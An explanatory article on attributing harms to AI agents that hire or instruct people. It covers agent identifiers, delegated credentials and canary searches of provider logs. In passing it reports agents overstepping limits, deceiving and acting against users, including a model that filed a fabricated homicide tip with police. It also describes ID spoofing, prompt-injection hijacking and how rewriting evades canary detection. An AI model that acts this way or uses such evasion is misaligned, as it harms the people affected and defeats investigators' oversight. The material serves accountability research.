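# Tracing a person's actions back to an AI's instructions: agent identifiers, logs and provenance records

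## What has to be traced when a person acts on an AI's instructions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, making purchases or booking services, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent with a payment card and an account on a freelance site can hire someone to photograph a building or carry a box across town, and a chatbot with neither can still persuade someone to do something. When a person hired or persuaded in this way does harm, police, insurers and courts want to know where the instruction came from. Attribution means linking the act, or the message behind it, to the particular AI system that produced the message and to whoever is responsible for that system.

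Police have long had to trace hired people back to whoever hired them, and online freelancing made this harder well before AI agents arrived. In April 2017, news outlets in Saskatoon, Canada, received a video in which a young woman confessed to helping send packages of baking soda that could be mistaken for anthrax. Police thought the confession was scripted, but they did not know who she was and spent months asking the public to identify her. According to Gizmodo's *Woman Makes Video for Fiverr, Gets Framed for Fake Anthrax Packages* (2017), her brother recognised her, and she explained that a client on Fiverr, a site for hiring freelancers, had paid her $35 to read an excerpt from a supposed new book. Until she was identified, the police had the video but not the client's messages, which she had saved as screenshots.

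When the client is an AI agent, the search has to continue past the client's account to the agent software, whoever started it and, usually, the company that hosts its model.

### A parcel for $25

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent posts a $25 errand on an online task marketplace, and nothing in the posting shows that it came from an AI. A freelancer accepts the errand, which is to collect a parcel, leave it at the reception of an office building before noon, and send a photograph. She never opens the parcel. Two days later someone breaks into the building, and investigators find that the parcel made the break-in possible.

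Apart from the break-in, most of this is plausible. The price is the median pay per worker that *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found on RentAHuman, a marketplace built for agents to hire people. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers received an offer for a similar but harmless delivery when he advertised his services there. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, an agent named Adi offered him $110 to take flowers and marketing materials to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

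### From the reception desk back to the operator

The investigator has to connect seven things: the act, the intermediary, the channel, the message, the session, the account and the operator. Here the act is leaving the parcel on the desk. Camera footage may identify the freelancer as the intermediary, the person who carries out the act whether or not they know that an AI instructed them. Her phone leads to the channel, which in this case is the marketplace. The marketplace can then provide the message, with the exact wording of the errand, the time it was posted and the client account that posted it.

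The steps so far resemble those in the Saskatoon case. The next thing to trace is the session in which a model wrote those words. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "instance" for one running copy of an AI system with its own user and history, roughly one chat session. The session belongs to an account with a provider, the company that hosts the model and can log the calls agents make to it. The account should identify the operator, the person or organisation that set the agent running.

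Two of these links are weaker than they look. An account does not identify an instance because, as Chan and colleagues point out, user accounts only separate the activities of different users. One operator may have dozens of sessions open under one account. An instance can also start others. In their example, a user tells one instance to run an influence campaign, and it creates many descendants that each target a single person. The instance that wrote the parcel errand might therefore have nothing about a break-in in its history, and the plan would be in the history of an instance one or two levels up.

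The other weak link is between the message and the session. The operator's software sits between the model and the marketplace, and the provider cannot see what it does, so the words in the provider's log may differ from those the freelancer read. If the model is self-hosted, meaning it runs on hardware its user controls, no provider logs the calls, and the message cannot be traced through a session and account.

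*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines a narrower, technical version of the problem, in which an investigator starts from an observed interaction that an agent produced and has to identify the operator responsible for deploying that agent. In the parcel case, people at the building saw only a freelancer with a box, so the investigator has to trace her actions back to the message before starting on the problem the paper defines.

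### Three separate things to prove

An investigator who rebuilds the whole chain is after three findings, and good evidence for one of them can be useless for another.

A trace has to establish that an AI gave the instruction, which can be hard even when everyone involved is talking to the press. An agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired a man in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, through RentAHuman to return a lobster to the sea. In an exchange quoted in Futurism's *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human*, the agent's anonymous handlers said it made almost all the decisions. They also admitted that they had stepped in a few times and had told it what the man's pictures showed, since it could not view them. When the agent scolded him for sending photographs instead of video, it was apparently putting a person's observation into its own words. Marketplace labels would not have helped. Mehta and Deshkumar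 found the client marked as "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks they examined.

An investigator also has to trace which instance of the model wrote the instruction and which operator was running that instance. Identifying the model only narrows the search to the provider's customers, and a popular model has very many.

The remaining finding is that the instruction caused the act. For the parcel, an investigator has to show that the freelancer left it there because of the errand, and that the break-in succeeded because of the parcel. Nobody is likely to dispute the first point much, since people rarely leave strangers' parcels in office buildings without a reason. Causation is harder to establish when an AI persuades someone without paying them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in 2021 that he meant to kill the Queen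 and received encouragement. The judge counted the chatbot's words among the reasons for his attempt, but Chail already had the plan when he raised it with the chatbot. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats any harm involving an agent as the end of a chain of causes, including the agent's training, its task and tools, and its errors along the way. On that view, an investigator should not expect to find the cause in a single log entry.

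In practice, evidence that proves one of these findings may not prove the others. A provider's log may prove that a certain session wrote the instructions for the errand without showing that anyone read them. The freelancer's phone may prove that she received an instruction and followed it exactly, but not who sent it.

### What the freelancer knew, and whose aim the AI served

The freelancer with the parcel doesn't know that her client is an AI or that the errand serves a crime. Rogers knew that he was dealing with an AI, and no crime was involved.

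The criminal liability of a person who acts on an AI's instructions depends mostly on what she knew about the crime. Krook, who works largely from English law, relies on the principle of the innocent agent, a person who is unknowingly used by someone else to commit a crime. (The word "agent" here has its older legal sense.) In the old case of *Saunders & Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child but did not convict the wife. An AI agent can use many people in this way by splitting a plan into errands that are each legal on their own. Krook thinks wilful ignorance may be enough for criminal liability, as when a freelancer suspects something and chooses not to ask.

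Whether the freelancer knew about the break-in also affects how far an investigator can rely on her as a source. If she didn't know, she has good reason to hand over her phone, but if she did, she has reason to wipe it and to blame an AI that may not exist.

A hired person who knew that her client was an AI may have evidence that nobody else has. Krook imagines an agent telling the person it hires that its user asked for one thing but it has decided on another. If the user is hidden and the logs are missing, the hired person is the only human anyone can identify, and that remark may be the only evidence of whether the crime was the user's idea or the agent's.

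The tracing should stop at a different point depending on whose idea the crime was. If the operator wanted the break-in, the chain ends with the operator, and the instructions typed into the agent are the best proof of intent. But an agent can arrive at an aim its operator never had. In Krook's example, a user asks an agent to make lots of money and returns weeks later to find an illegal pyramid scheme, staffed by freelancers the agent hired. If the operator in the parcel example had asked only for a report on a rival firm's prices, identifying the operator would explain little. The investigator would need the contents of the session, including any written reasoning the model produced, to see where the idea of entering the building first appears.

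The aim may also have come from an outsider. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or email so that an agent that reads it follows the attacker's instructions. Mehta and Deshkumar list hijacked agents among the threats to such marketplaces, though they found no instance of one. Tracing would then have to continue past the operator, who is also a victim, to whoever planted the text.

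### Who holds which records

After the break-in, five parties hold pieces of the parcel case.

| Party | What it holds | What it cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freelancer | The errand, any messages, the client's display name, her own photograph of the parcel, the payment | Whether the client was an AI; what the parcel was for |
| Marketplace | The posting, its time and price, the client account and how it connected to the site | The model and session behind the client account |
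| Payment firm | The paying and receiving accounts, the amount, the time | The errand, beyond a reference line |
| Provider | The input and output of each model call, its time, session and account; sometimes the model's written reasoning | Whether anyone received the message, or did what it asked |
| Building | Footage, the visitor log, the parcel, the damage | Anything before the freelancer came through the door |

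The most important split is between the building's owner, who sees the act but can't trace it to an account, and the AI provider, which has the account and every word that passed through it but can't see the act. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. Even a provider that wants to help has trouble finding the right session, because a report of a break-in contains nothing to identify it among the very many running at the time. The same gap separated Hugging Face, the AI hosting company that agents attacked in July 2026, from OpenAI, whose evaluation had produced those agents, until the two companies' investigations converged.

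A smaller and much simpler incident from the same month shows the gap. On July 18 the Philadelphia police received a tip through a public web form from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. The model claimed to have seen a man matching a suspect's description near the scene of an unsolved homicide, and it left the name and contact boxes blank. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* explains that the model was in a routine test that had it invent sample tasks on random web pages and carry them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but did not mention submitting forms.

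So the police had a text with no sender, and Anthropic had no particular reason to open the full record it held. According to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), Anthropic came across the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, more than eleven weeks after the tip arrived. (PhillyVoice puts the notice a day later.) Admittedly, nobody was trying to trace the tip, because a spam filter had caught it. But investigators will seldom find records as accessible as these, since Anthropic was both operator and provider and had no wish to hide anything from the police.

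Many logs are also kept for less than eleven weeks. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If the parcel investigator needs six weeks to trace the footage to the marketplace's client account, the session log may already have been deleted.

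Chocron and colleagues grant that ordinary methods, such as platform records, financial trails and court orders, are still enough for individual incidents. But each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and they worry that agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. They therefore argue for a shortcut, in which an investigator places distinctive content where the agent will read it and the provider searches its logs for a match.

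### Who is trying to stop the tracing

How useful any of these records is depends on whether someone is working against the investigator and how capable that person is. Three levels of opposition are worth distinguishing.

Some operators are careless rather than malicious, as in Anthropic's test and in an example from Chocron and colleagues, where a customer-retention agent finds that messages that make customers feel guilty reduce cancellations, and escalates to harassment. The records in such cases are those left by ordinary business. They may be unlabelled, scattered or already deleted, but nobody has falsified them.

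A malicious human operator expects an investigation and prepares for it, so records that depend on the operator's honesty, such as the name on an account or a label the agent attaches to itself, lose much of their value. Records that others make and keep, such as the logs of the company hosting the model, are more reliable. Such records will often exist, since Chocron and colleagues observe that even serious attackers have kept using hosted models because those are the most capable ones they can easily get.

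Tracing would be hardest if a capable AI avoided being traced, whatever its operator wanted. The operator might then know as little as the police, and the AI would have helped write some of the records. There is little evidence of this so far. In June 2026, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, listed 44 cases of agents acting against their users' clear intentions. Of these, 25 involved some deception as well as overreach, but no agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs. METR says it cannot rule out much worse cases that companies missed or did not report.

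This level matters because an AI without a body needs people for physical acts. Krook argues that by hiring people, an AI can use their hands, vehicles and senses without waiting for better robots. It also has to tell them what to do, and each instruction leaves a trace with a person whose memory and phone the AI does not control.

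## The case for giving every agent a verifiable identifier

The freelancer in the parcel case can show investigators the exact wording of her errand, but nothing in it identifies the AI that wrote it or the AI's operator. One solution is to require agents to identify themselves before they can hire anyone. The marketplace would store the agent's identifier with the posting, so the police could look up the source of the errand.

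Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) expect that, without identifiers, some later attacks will be harder to trace than July's attack on Hugging Face, which investigators eventually traced to OpenAI. They warn that an operator may hide their involvement, or an AI may be running with no human behind it, and the victims would then have no recourse. Chan and colleagues add that other fields have solved similar problems. An aircraft's tail number can be used to look up its maintenance history, and a serial number lets a manufacturer recall a faulty product. These numbers work because each refers to one object, whereas the documentation for an AI system covers every copy.

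### What an ID would contain

Chan and colleagues define an ID as a container for an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance. In their simplest version, it combines a code shared by every instance of the same system with a code unique to that instance. The attributes are any other information that might help someone deal with the instance, such as past incidents involving it, safety test results or the name of the company running it. An ID can contain this information or link to it.

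They tentatively suggest that providers start with the system's documentation, a database of known incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They would attach the user's name only in high-stakes settings, such as an AI that interfaces with critical infrastructure, and perhaps show it only to government authorities. So in an ordinary case, the police could learn which provider to approach and which session to ask about, but they could not identify a suspect from the ID alone.

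Existing labels don't give an agent a verifiable identity. A program that uses an online service usually presents an API token, a kind of password, but the token only identifies a user or device to that service. A request may also include the name of the AI system, but anyone can copy that name.

The links between instances matter most when an agent divides its work. In the parcel case, investigators could follow a link in the ID from the instance that wrote the errand to the one whose history contained the plan. Providers can easily add such a link when they can see that one instance came from another, as when a user branches off from a saved chat. They can't add it when the user's own software combines the outputs of several instances into a new system. Chan and colleagues think more reliable linking might require providers to compare what the same user typed into different sessions, which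 is invasive, so they would reserve it for high-stakes uses.

### How someone could fake an ID

An ID is worth storing only if the marketplace can rely on it. According to Chan and colleagues, this requires that the ID arrives as its author created it, the author is who they claim to be, the ID belongs to the instance presenting it, and the recipient trusts the author. They describe an attack on each condition except trust and name an existing technique that could help against each attack.

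| Attack | What the attacker does | Existing defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering | Changes the ID on its way to the recipient | TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections |
| ID spoofing | Invents an ID and claims that someone else issued it | The issuer's digital signature, with a trusted third party confirming whose key it is |
| Instance spoofing | Uses somebody's genuine ID for a different agent | A cryptographic link between the ID and a particular output, as in the media provenance standard C2PA |

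The provider digitally signs the ID with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This stops an operator from making up an ID and attributing it to a well-known AI company.

Instance spoofing is the most worrying of these attacks for an investigator because it can lead the police to an innocent operator. A signature doesn't prevent it, since the provider really did issue the ID. The recipient has to check that the ID belongs with the message it came with. This is harder if the operator's software has shortened the model's request to fit a form, because the posting no longer matches what the model wrote and the recipient can't easily tell an honest edit from a forgery.

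Chan and colleagues leave aside how a recipient decides whom to trust. They also distinguish verification from accuracy, since a provider can sign information that is wrong. They note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system's published documentation. An ID linking to that documentation could have passed every check and still misinformed the reader.

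### A scam call traced through its ID

Chan and colleagues illustrate the proposal with the example of a user who sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly hosted by different providers, and directs each to make calls through a telephone service. Each sub-agent gives the service its ID, which contains the provider's name and a link to the original agent. The service connects the call and stores the ID in its call detail record, the entry a phone company keeps for every call.

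When victims complain, the telephone company tells the police, who use the stored IDs to find the providers. The police get a warrant if they need one to see the providers' logs. They then follow the links between the IDs from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user, even though no single provider saw the whole scheme.

Chan and colleagues conclude that IDs would save time in this scenario but might not let the police do anything they couldn't do otherwise. If the telephone company had recorded the sub-agents' internet addresses, the police could have asked internet service providers to trace them. But the time saved matters a good deal, because a provider may delete its logs after 30 days.

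They would concentrate any ID requirement on services through which an AI can directly affect the world, rather than require IDs everywhere, because IDs bring burdens and risks of their own. Their examples are large financial transactions and services for contacting people, including crowdwork platforms, telephone services and online messaging. An AI that can persuade people to act for it can have a much larger effect than one confined to a computer. The parcel errand shows why the second category is needed, since a $25 payment would not trigger a rule about large transactions but hiring a stranger through a marketplace would trigger one about contacting people.

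### Separating the agent from its user

Investigators need to know who authorised an agent as well as which instance acted. At present, an agent often uses its user's login, so the service's log attributes the actions of both to the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in online, calls this an accountability gap. A user could therefore blame their own actions on the agent, and an investigator could blame the user for something the agent did unasked.

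South proposes replacing impersonation with delegation. When a program sends a service a request, it presents an access token, a small digital file specifying what the program may do. In a delegated token, the "sub" field identifies the user who granted the authority, and the "act" field (short for "actor") identifies the agent using it. The service can copy both into its log. For the parcel errand, the marketplace would record which agent posted the job and which account holder's authority it used.

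This works well when one company controls the agent, the tools and the login system. It gets harder when an agent passes part of its task to an agent in a different organisation. The service that receives the final request has to verify the whole chain back to the original user, and each agent should give the next one narrower permissions than it received. Withdrawing permission is also difficult. Some tokens let an agent make a more restricted copy for a helper without contacting the issuer, so a user who cancels the original has no clear way to cancel the copies immediately. South calls this problem largely unsolved and suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, so that a late cancellation does less damage.

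Delegated tokens also don't cover agents that click through websites as a person would. Such an agent uses the same page and buttons as its user, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell the agent's actions from the user's. Web Bot Auth, a proposal for signing web requests, would let a website confirm which agent platform a visit came from, but not which user the agent was acting for.

A related scheme from Google, the Agent Payments Protocol, would preserve the user's instruction as well. It would store the user's high-level request in a signed record called an Intent Mandate, and the specific purchase in another signed record. If the operator in the parcel case had signed a request for a report on a rival's prices and the agent had then paid for a delivery to the rival's reception desk, the mismatch between the two records would be good evidence that the delivery was not the operator's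 idea. However, an operator who planned a crime could sign an innocent request and give the real one elsewhere.

### Number plates for agents

Many operators would object to showing their identity to every freelancer and website their agents deal with. Hadfield and colleagues describe a proposal from an August 2026 workshop to use pairwise pseudonymous identifiers instead, which tie an agent to a legally responsible person without revealing who that person is.

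To get a pseudonymous identifier, an agent has to register with a third party and name its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The agent then shows others only the pseudonym. Hadfield and colleagues compare it to a number plate, which means little to other drivers but lets someone with a good reason find the owner through the registry. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through due process of law, after the agent has caused harm.

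In existing login standards, a "pairwise" identifier gives a user a different pseudonym at each service, so the services cannot match their records. If agent registries work the same way, the marketplace and the payment firm in the parcel case would hold different pseudonyms for the same client. The police would need the registry to show that both pseudonyms belong to that client, which would make the registry's evidence the most important in the case.

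The registry would hold an agent profile behind the pseudonym. Hadfield and colleagues want it to include the models and suppliers behind the agent, the identity of its principal, and the limits of what the agent may do and who approved them. The profile could also describe the agent's purpose in general terms. Because people can copy, split and merge agents, the system would have to track each agent's ancestry, whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

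They think industry could start building this from existing and proposed standards, without new legislation. The main weakness is that checking would be optional. Depending on the risk of the transaction, a business could examine the full profile, confirm only that a pseudonym exists, or ignore identity altogether. A marketplace handling a $25 delivery would have little reason to choose anything but the cheapest option, since the parcel would not look dangerous until afterwards.

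Researchers, AI developers and government institutes who met in Singapore in May 2026 included a similar aim, "traceable identity", among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They want every agent to have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that cover only certain permissions, expire after a certain time and cannot be passed on by the agent. People could then check what they are dealing with, investigators could later link actions to the right agent, and someone could step in when an agent malfunctioned.

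The principle divides the work among several companies. The model's developer supplies verifiable information about the model, the agent's developer builds the system that issues credentials, and the operator keeps the credentials up to date. The cloud platform ties each credential to the computing environment where the agent is supposed to run, which helps defend against instance spoofing because a stolen credential won't work anywhere else. Permanent credentials make little sense for the many agents that exist only for one short task. If these agents get temporary credentials, someone has to keep a record of who held each one long after it expires, so that the agent's past actions can still be traced.

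### What agents actually show today

Few agents carry anything like these IDs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI. Only seven had both a published, stable user-agent string (the label a program sends to describe itself to a website) and published internet addresses, which together let websites verify an agent's visits. Six used labels like Chrome's and home or local internet addresses, which made their visits look like a person's.

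ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents that signed its web requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. This falls well short of what Chan and colleagues propose, because it identifies the product but not the user it was acting for.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and some developers may do more than they document. But developers also have commercial reasons not to identify their agents. Websites often block automated visitors, and the developer of the Browser Use agent advertises that the agent gets past such defences and browses "like a human". Amazon has threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

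In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on the problem in early 2026. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked basic questions in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), including what information an agent's identity must contain and whether that identity should be fixed or last only for a task. The paper drew more than 600 responses. NIST followed it on October 27 with ten design principles, which Booth presented on its blog in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as having its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and call for a tamper-evident record of its actions that the agent cannot alter.

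These are principles for designing identity systems, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet them all. A practice guide is still to come. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a description of a conference session listed for November 10, describes the centre's demonstration project as planned. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an August report for the Australian government, also lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other safety measures depend on.

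More detailed designs exist, but they have little official standing. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, lets individuals post drafts for discussion. One of these, by Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, derives an agent's identifier from the signed document created when someone sets the agent up:

agent_id = sha256(canonical_json(agent_genesis))

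The function "canonical_json" puts the agent's setup document, "agent_genesis", into a standard format, and SHA-256 turns the result into a short fingerprint that would change if the document changed. Every request would also carry an owner ID traceable to a legally identifiable person or organisation. Each record of an action would contain the fingerprint of the agent's previous record, and a gap in this chain would count as evidence that records had been forged or omitted.

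Such records would help an investigator, but nobody has to keep them. The IETF lists the draft as an individual submission with no formal standing in its standards process. It expires on December 3, 2026 unless the author renews it.

### The parcel with an ID attached

If the marketplace in the parcel case had required an ID from every agent and stored it with each posting, the investigation would still have begun with camera footage that led to the freelancer and a phone that led to the marketplace. But the marketplace's record of the $25 errand would also have included the name of the AI provider, the identifier of the instance, and a signature showing that the provider issued that identifier.

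The police could then ask the provider for one particular session. That session would contain the text of the errand but no mention of a break-in. The ID would link to the instance that created this one, whose session might contain the whole plan, with the parcel as one of several errands. If the agent had used a delegated credential, the marketplace's log would also identify the account holder who authorized it. If the identifiers were pseudonymous, the police would have to ask the registry for the account holder's name.

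An agent ID would help most in tracing a message to the session that produced it. The police could use the ID to go straight to the right provider, whereas without it they would have a few sentences of text and no indication of whom to ask.

However, if the log has been deleted by the time the police look for it, the identifier may lead only to an account. It also leads to the wrong person if someone hijacked the agent through a prompt injection, since the agent would still present its owner's valid ID. The police would have to read the session to discover that the instruction came from someone else.

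### Borrowed IDs and agents without any

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an ID system can fail in several ways. A person can lend an ID to someone else, or use it themselves to buy something for that person, as adults sometimes buy alcohol for minors. They think people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation. This is reasonable for an ID that someone has used for years, but not for a new one, which has no reputation to lose.

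When users run agents without a provider, for instance on a self-hosted model, nobody issues an ID automatically. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues free security certificates to websites, so that honest users could still access services that require IDs. But Let's Encrypt only checks that an applicant controls a web address, and a similar service for agents might not establish who was applying. South describes this danger in another setting, where open registration lets anyone obtain credentials for an agent without a link to a real developer or organisation. Police could verify an ID issued this way, but it wouldn't help them find the person behind the agent.

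False accusations are another risk. If someone uses another person's ID for spam or a cyberattack, the ID's owner may lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore say that an ID should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation or be treated as conclusive. In the parcel case, the police would want to see the errand in the provider's log and a matching payment before accusing the operator.

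Supporters reply that businesses and others who deal with agents can refuse or slow down those without IDs. A telephone service could demand an ID before connecting an agent, and a bank could demand one before a large transfer. Chan and colleagues point to HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, which became the norm without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned users about sites that lacked it. If agents with IDs got faster and better service, most operators would have a reason to adopt IDs.

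They themselves would let services limit how often an agent without an ID can make requests, which is milder than refusing it access. This would hinder someone who wants to make ten thousand scam calls but barely affect someone who needs one parcel delivered. To stop that errand, the marketplace would have to refuse the agent. Hood's draft does require systems that follow it to refuse an agent whose identifier they cannot resolve, but following the draft is voluntary.

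Refusal also works only if the marketplace knows that its client is an agent, and RentAHuman's "human" labels show that a marketplace's own records may reveal little about this. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could use CAPTCHA-style puzzles and require IDs from anyone who fails, but they regard this as a stopgap because software has become better at passing such tests. The more durable alternative is to have people prove that they are human, which burdens everyone in order to identify the agents. Hadfield and colleagues list this among the burdens that an ID system must limit.

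### What caller ID suggests

The US already has something similar for phone calls. Scammers often make calls appear to come from someone else's number, and since 2021 federal rules have required large phone companies to authenticate caller ID through a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that originates a call signs it and states how much it knows about the caller. At the highest level, A, it vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer has the right to use the number. The signature can be lost when a call passes through older equipment that doesn't use internet technology.

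The system's weakness became obvious in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a former state party official who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, had nevertheless signed them at level A. It later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

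Every cryptographic check on those calls could have succeeded, because the signature was real even though the phone company had vouched for something untrue. Chan and colleagues left aside this question of whether the signer can be trusted. A registry or AI provider that signs agent IDs without checking its customers would create the same problem, and a marketplace that refuses unsigned agents would still admit those customers' agents.

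Investigators also used traceback, in which an industry group asks each phone company where it received a call from, working backwards to the source. US rules require phone companies to answer. In this case, traceback led to Lingo and to the Texas company that had placed the calls. One success is not enough to judge how often the method works, but it does show that agent IDs would need to be backed by a duty on marketplaces, registries and AI providers to answer quickly when an investigator asks who is behind an identifier.

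Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had ordered the calls, was one step further back in the chain. The public learned his name when a magician told NBC News that Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording.

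## The case for searching the model provider's logs

An agent ID helps only if someone issued one and the marketplace asked to see it. Most capable agents call a hosted model, so they leave a record in the provider's log even when neither happened. Chocron and colleagues argue that investigators lack only a way to find the right entry among what may be millions of simultaneous sessions.

Searching the provider's logs works only while operators keep using hosted models, as attackers did in two recent cases. A group suspected of working for the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. A lone attacker combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Renting an openly available model from a hosting company doesn't avoid the log either, because the calls pass through that company's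 servers under an account.

Searching logs also burdens honest users less than an ID system does. They don't have to register their agents in advance or show an identifier to every website, and the provider searches only when it receives a request about a particular incident.

### Planting something to search for

The proposed method relies on a canary, an old idea in computer security. A company that suspects an employee of leaking documents can leave a decoy file containing a unique detail and wait for that detail to turn up elsewhere. Here, the investigator plants a unique detail in something an agent will read, and when the agent passes it to its model, the provider logs it.

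Suppose that the freelancer in the parcel case had become suspicious before making the delivery and called the police while the client was still answering her messages. With her permission, the police could write the next reply themselves. The protocol would then have four steps:

1. **Inject.** The police work out what the agent reads and what it has to understand to do its job. They draw a few signals at random from a long list, keep the draw secret, and work the signals into the reply.
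2. **Request.** They note when the agent read the reply and add a margin on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks. They send the signals and this time window to each participating provider.
3. **Search.** Each provider checks every session that was active in the window and counts how many of the signals appear in its input.
4. **Return.** The provider ranks the sessions that reach a set score. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the list to the police for further investigation.

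The provider searches its own logs, so the police don't see the contents of unrelated sessions. Only an authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, could send a request, and the provider would limit and record the requests it accepts. The design assumes that the provider is honest and keeps the request secret from the operator.

Some agents don't accept messages, so the investigator has to predict where they will go next. An agent working through a company's staff directory is fairly predictable, as is one that keeps harassing the same person. The investigator plants canaries along the expected route, each with a trigger that records when something reads it. If the prediction is wrong, the investigator learns nothing, but no innocent person comes under suspicion, because a canary that no agent reads never enters a log.

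### Exact text and meaning

The simplest canary is a string that is very unlikely to occur anywhere else. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, in a message to a support agent. The provider searches for that exact string. In their tests, this search found every code placed in a conversation, as long as the operator was not filtering what the agent read.

Ordinary software can lose a string by accident. A voice agent may mishear a code, a long-running agent may replace old messages with a short summary, and web agents often strip a page down before the model sees it. Even when a language model did the stripping, each visible string that the paper plots got through more than 60% of the time.

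Exact strings are much less useful against an operator who expects them, since any rewording of the incoming text can destroy the match. For these cases the paper proposes semantic canaries, whose signal is a property of the content rather than particular words. The property might be the caller's mood or a habit of speech in a phone call, or the page's purpose or layout on a web page. The provider finds these properties with a classifier, a small model it has trained to recognise each one.

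A single property doesn't identify anyone, because plenty of people are angry when they write to an agent. A combination can. Let *N* be the full list of *n* properties, and let *K* be the *k* properties that the investigator drew from it. If *F* is the set of properties that the classifier finds in a session, the session matches when

|*F* ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*

At least *m* of the *k* planted properties must appear. In the main comparison, the investigator drew five properties from the list of 30 for conversations, which can be done in 142,506 ways, and required at least three to appear.

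The scheme's security depends on keeping the draw secret. An operator may know the whole list and both numbers, but they don't know which five properties the police chose. They have to remove at least three of those five to escape a match, so to be certain of escaping they would have to remove 28 of the 30.

Chocron and colleagues also try to choose properties that the agent needs. An agent that manipulates people has to notice whether the person it is writing to is frightened or annoyed, so an operator who hides these emotions from the model also makes the agent worse at manipulation. They call this a trade-off between evasion and usefulness, and they tested how much usefulness an operator loses by evading detection.

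### What the tests found

The tests covered three kinds of agent: one that converses with people, one that collects information from web pages, and one that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable practice websites. Each test planted five properties as canaries. Under generic rephrasing, the operator's software rewrote everything the agent read without a list of the possible canaries. Under informed rewriting, the software had the full list but no record of which canaries had been drawn for the test.

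| Setting | Properties required | Found, no opposition | Found, generic rephrasing | Found, informed rewriting | Innocent inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Cyber tasks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Of the three, conversations are the closest to an AI instructing people, and they are also where the method works least well against someone trying to evade it. The provider found nearly all the marked conversations when nobody interfered, but it missed about one in six after generic rephrasing and four in five after rewriting by someone who knew how the marking worked. On these figures, the police would usually catch an operator who took no precautions or only general ones, but would usually miss one who had studied the scheme.

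Web pages did better because a page's menus, headings and text all repeat its purpose, so a property removed from one place survives in another. A two-line message to a freelancer is too short for this kind of repetition. In the web test, however, the provider also flagged one innocent page in ten. Requiring all five properties cut that rate to 2.0%, but the provider then found only 86.3% of the marked pages.

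The provider faces a similar choice with conversations. If it requires only two of the five properties, it finds 97.6% of marked conversations after generic rephrasing, but it also flags 14.2% of innocent ones. Planting more properties works better. With nine planted and four required, the provider finds 99.4% of marked conversations without opposition and 47% after informed rewriting. But the police need enough text to plant nine properties, and a freelancer delivering a parcel may send only two or three short messages.

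Informed rewriting also made the agent less useful to its operator. In the conversations with nine properties, it more than doubled the length of messages and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. Losing a quarter of the times and street numbers would be a serious problem for an agent arranging a delivery. In the cyber tests, the agent solved 46% of the practice tasks on unmarked pages, 31% with seven properties planted, and only 9% after informed rewriting.

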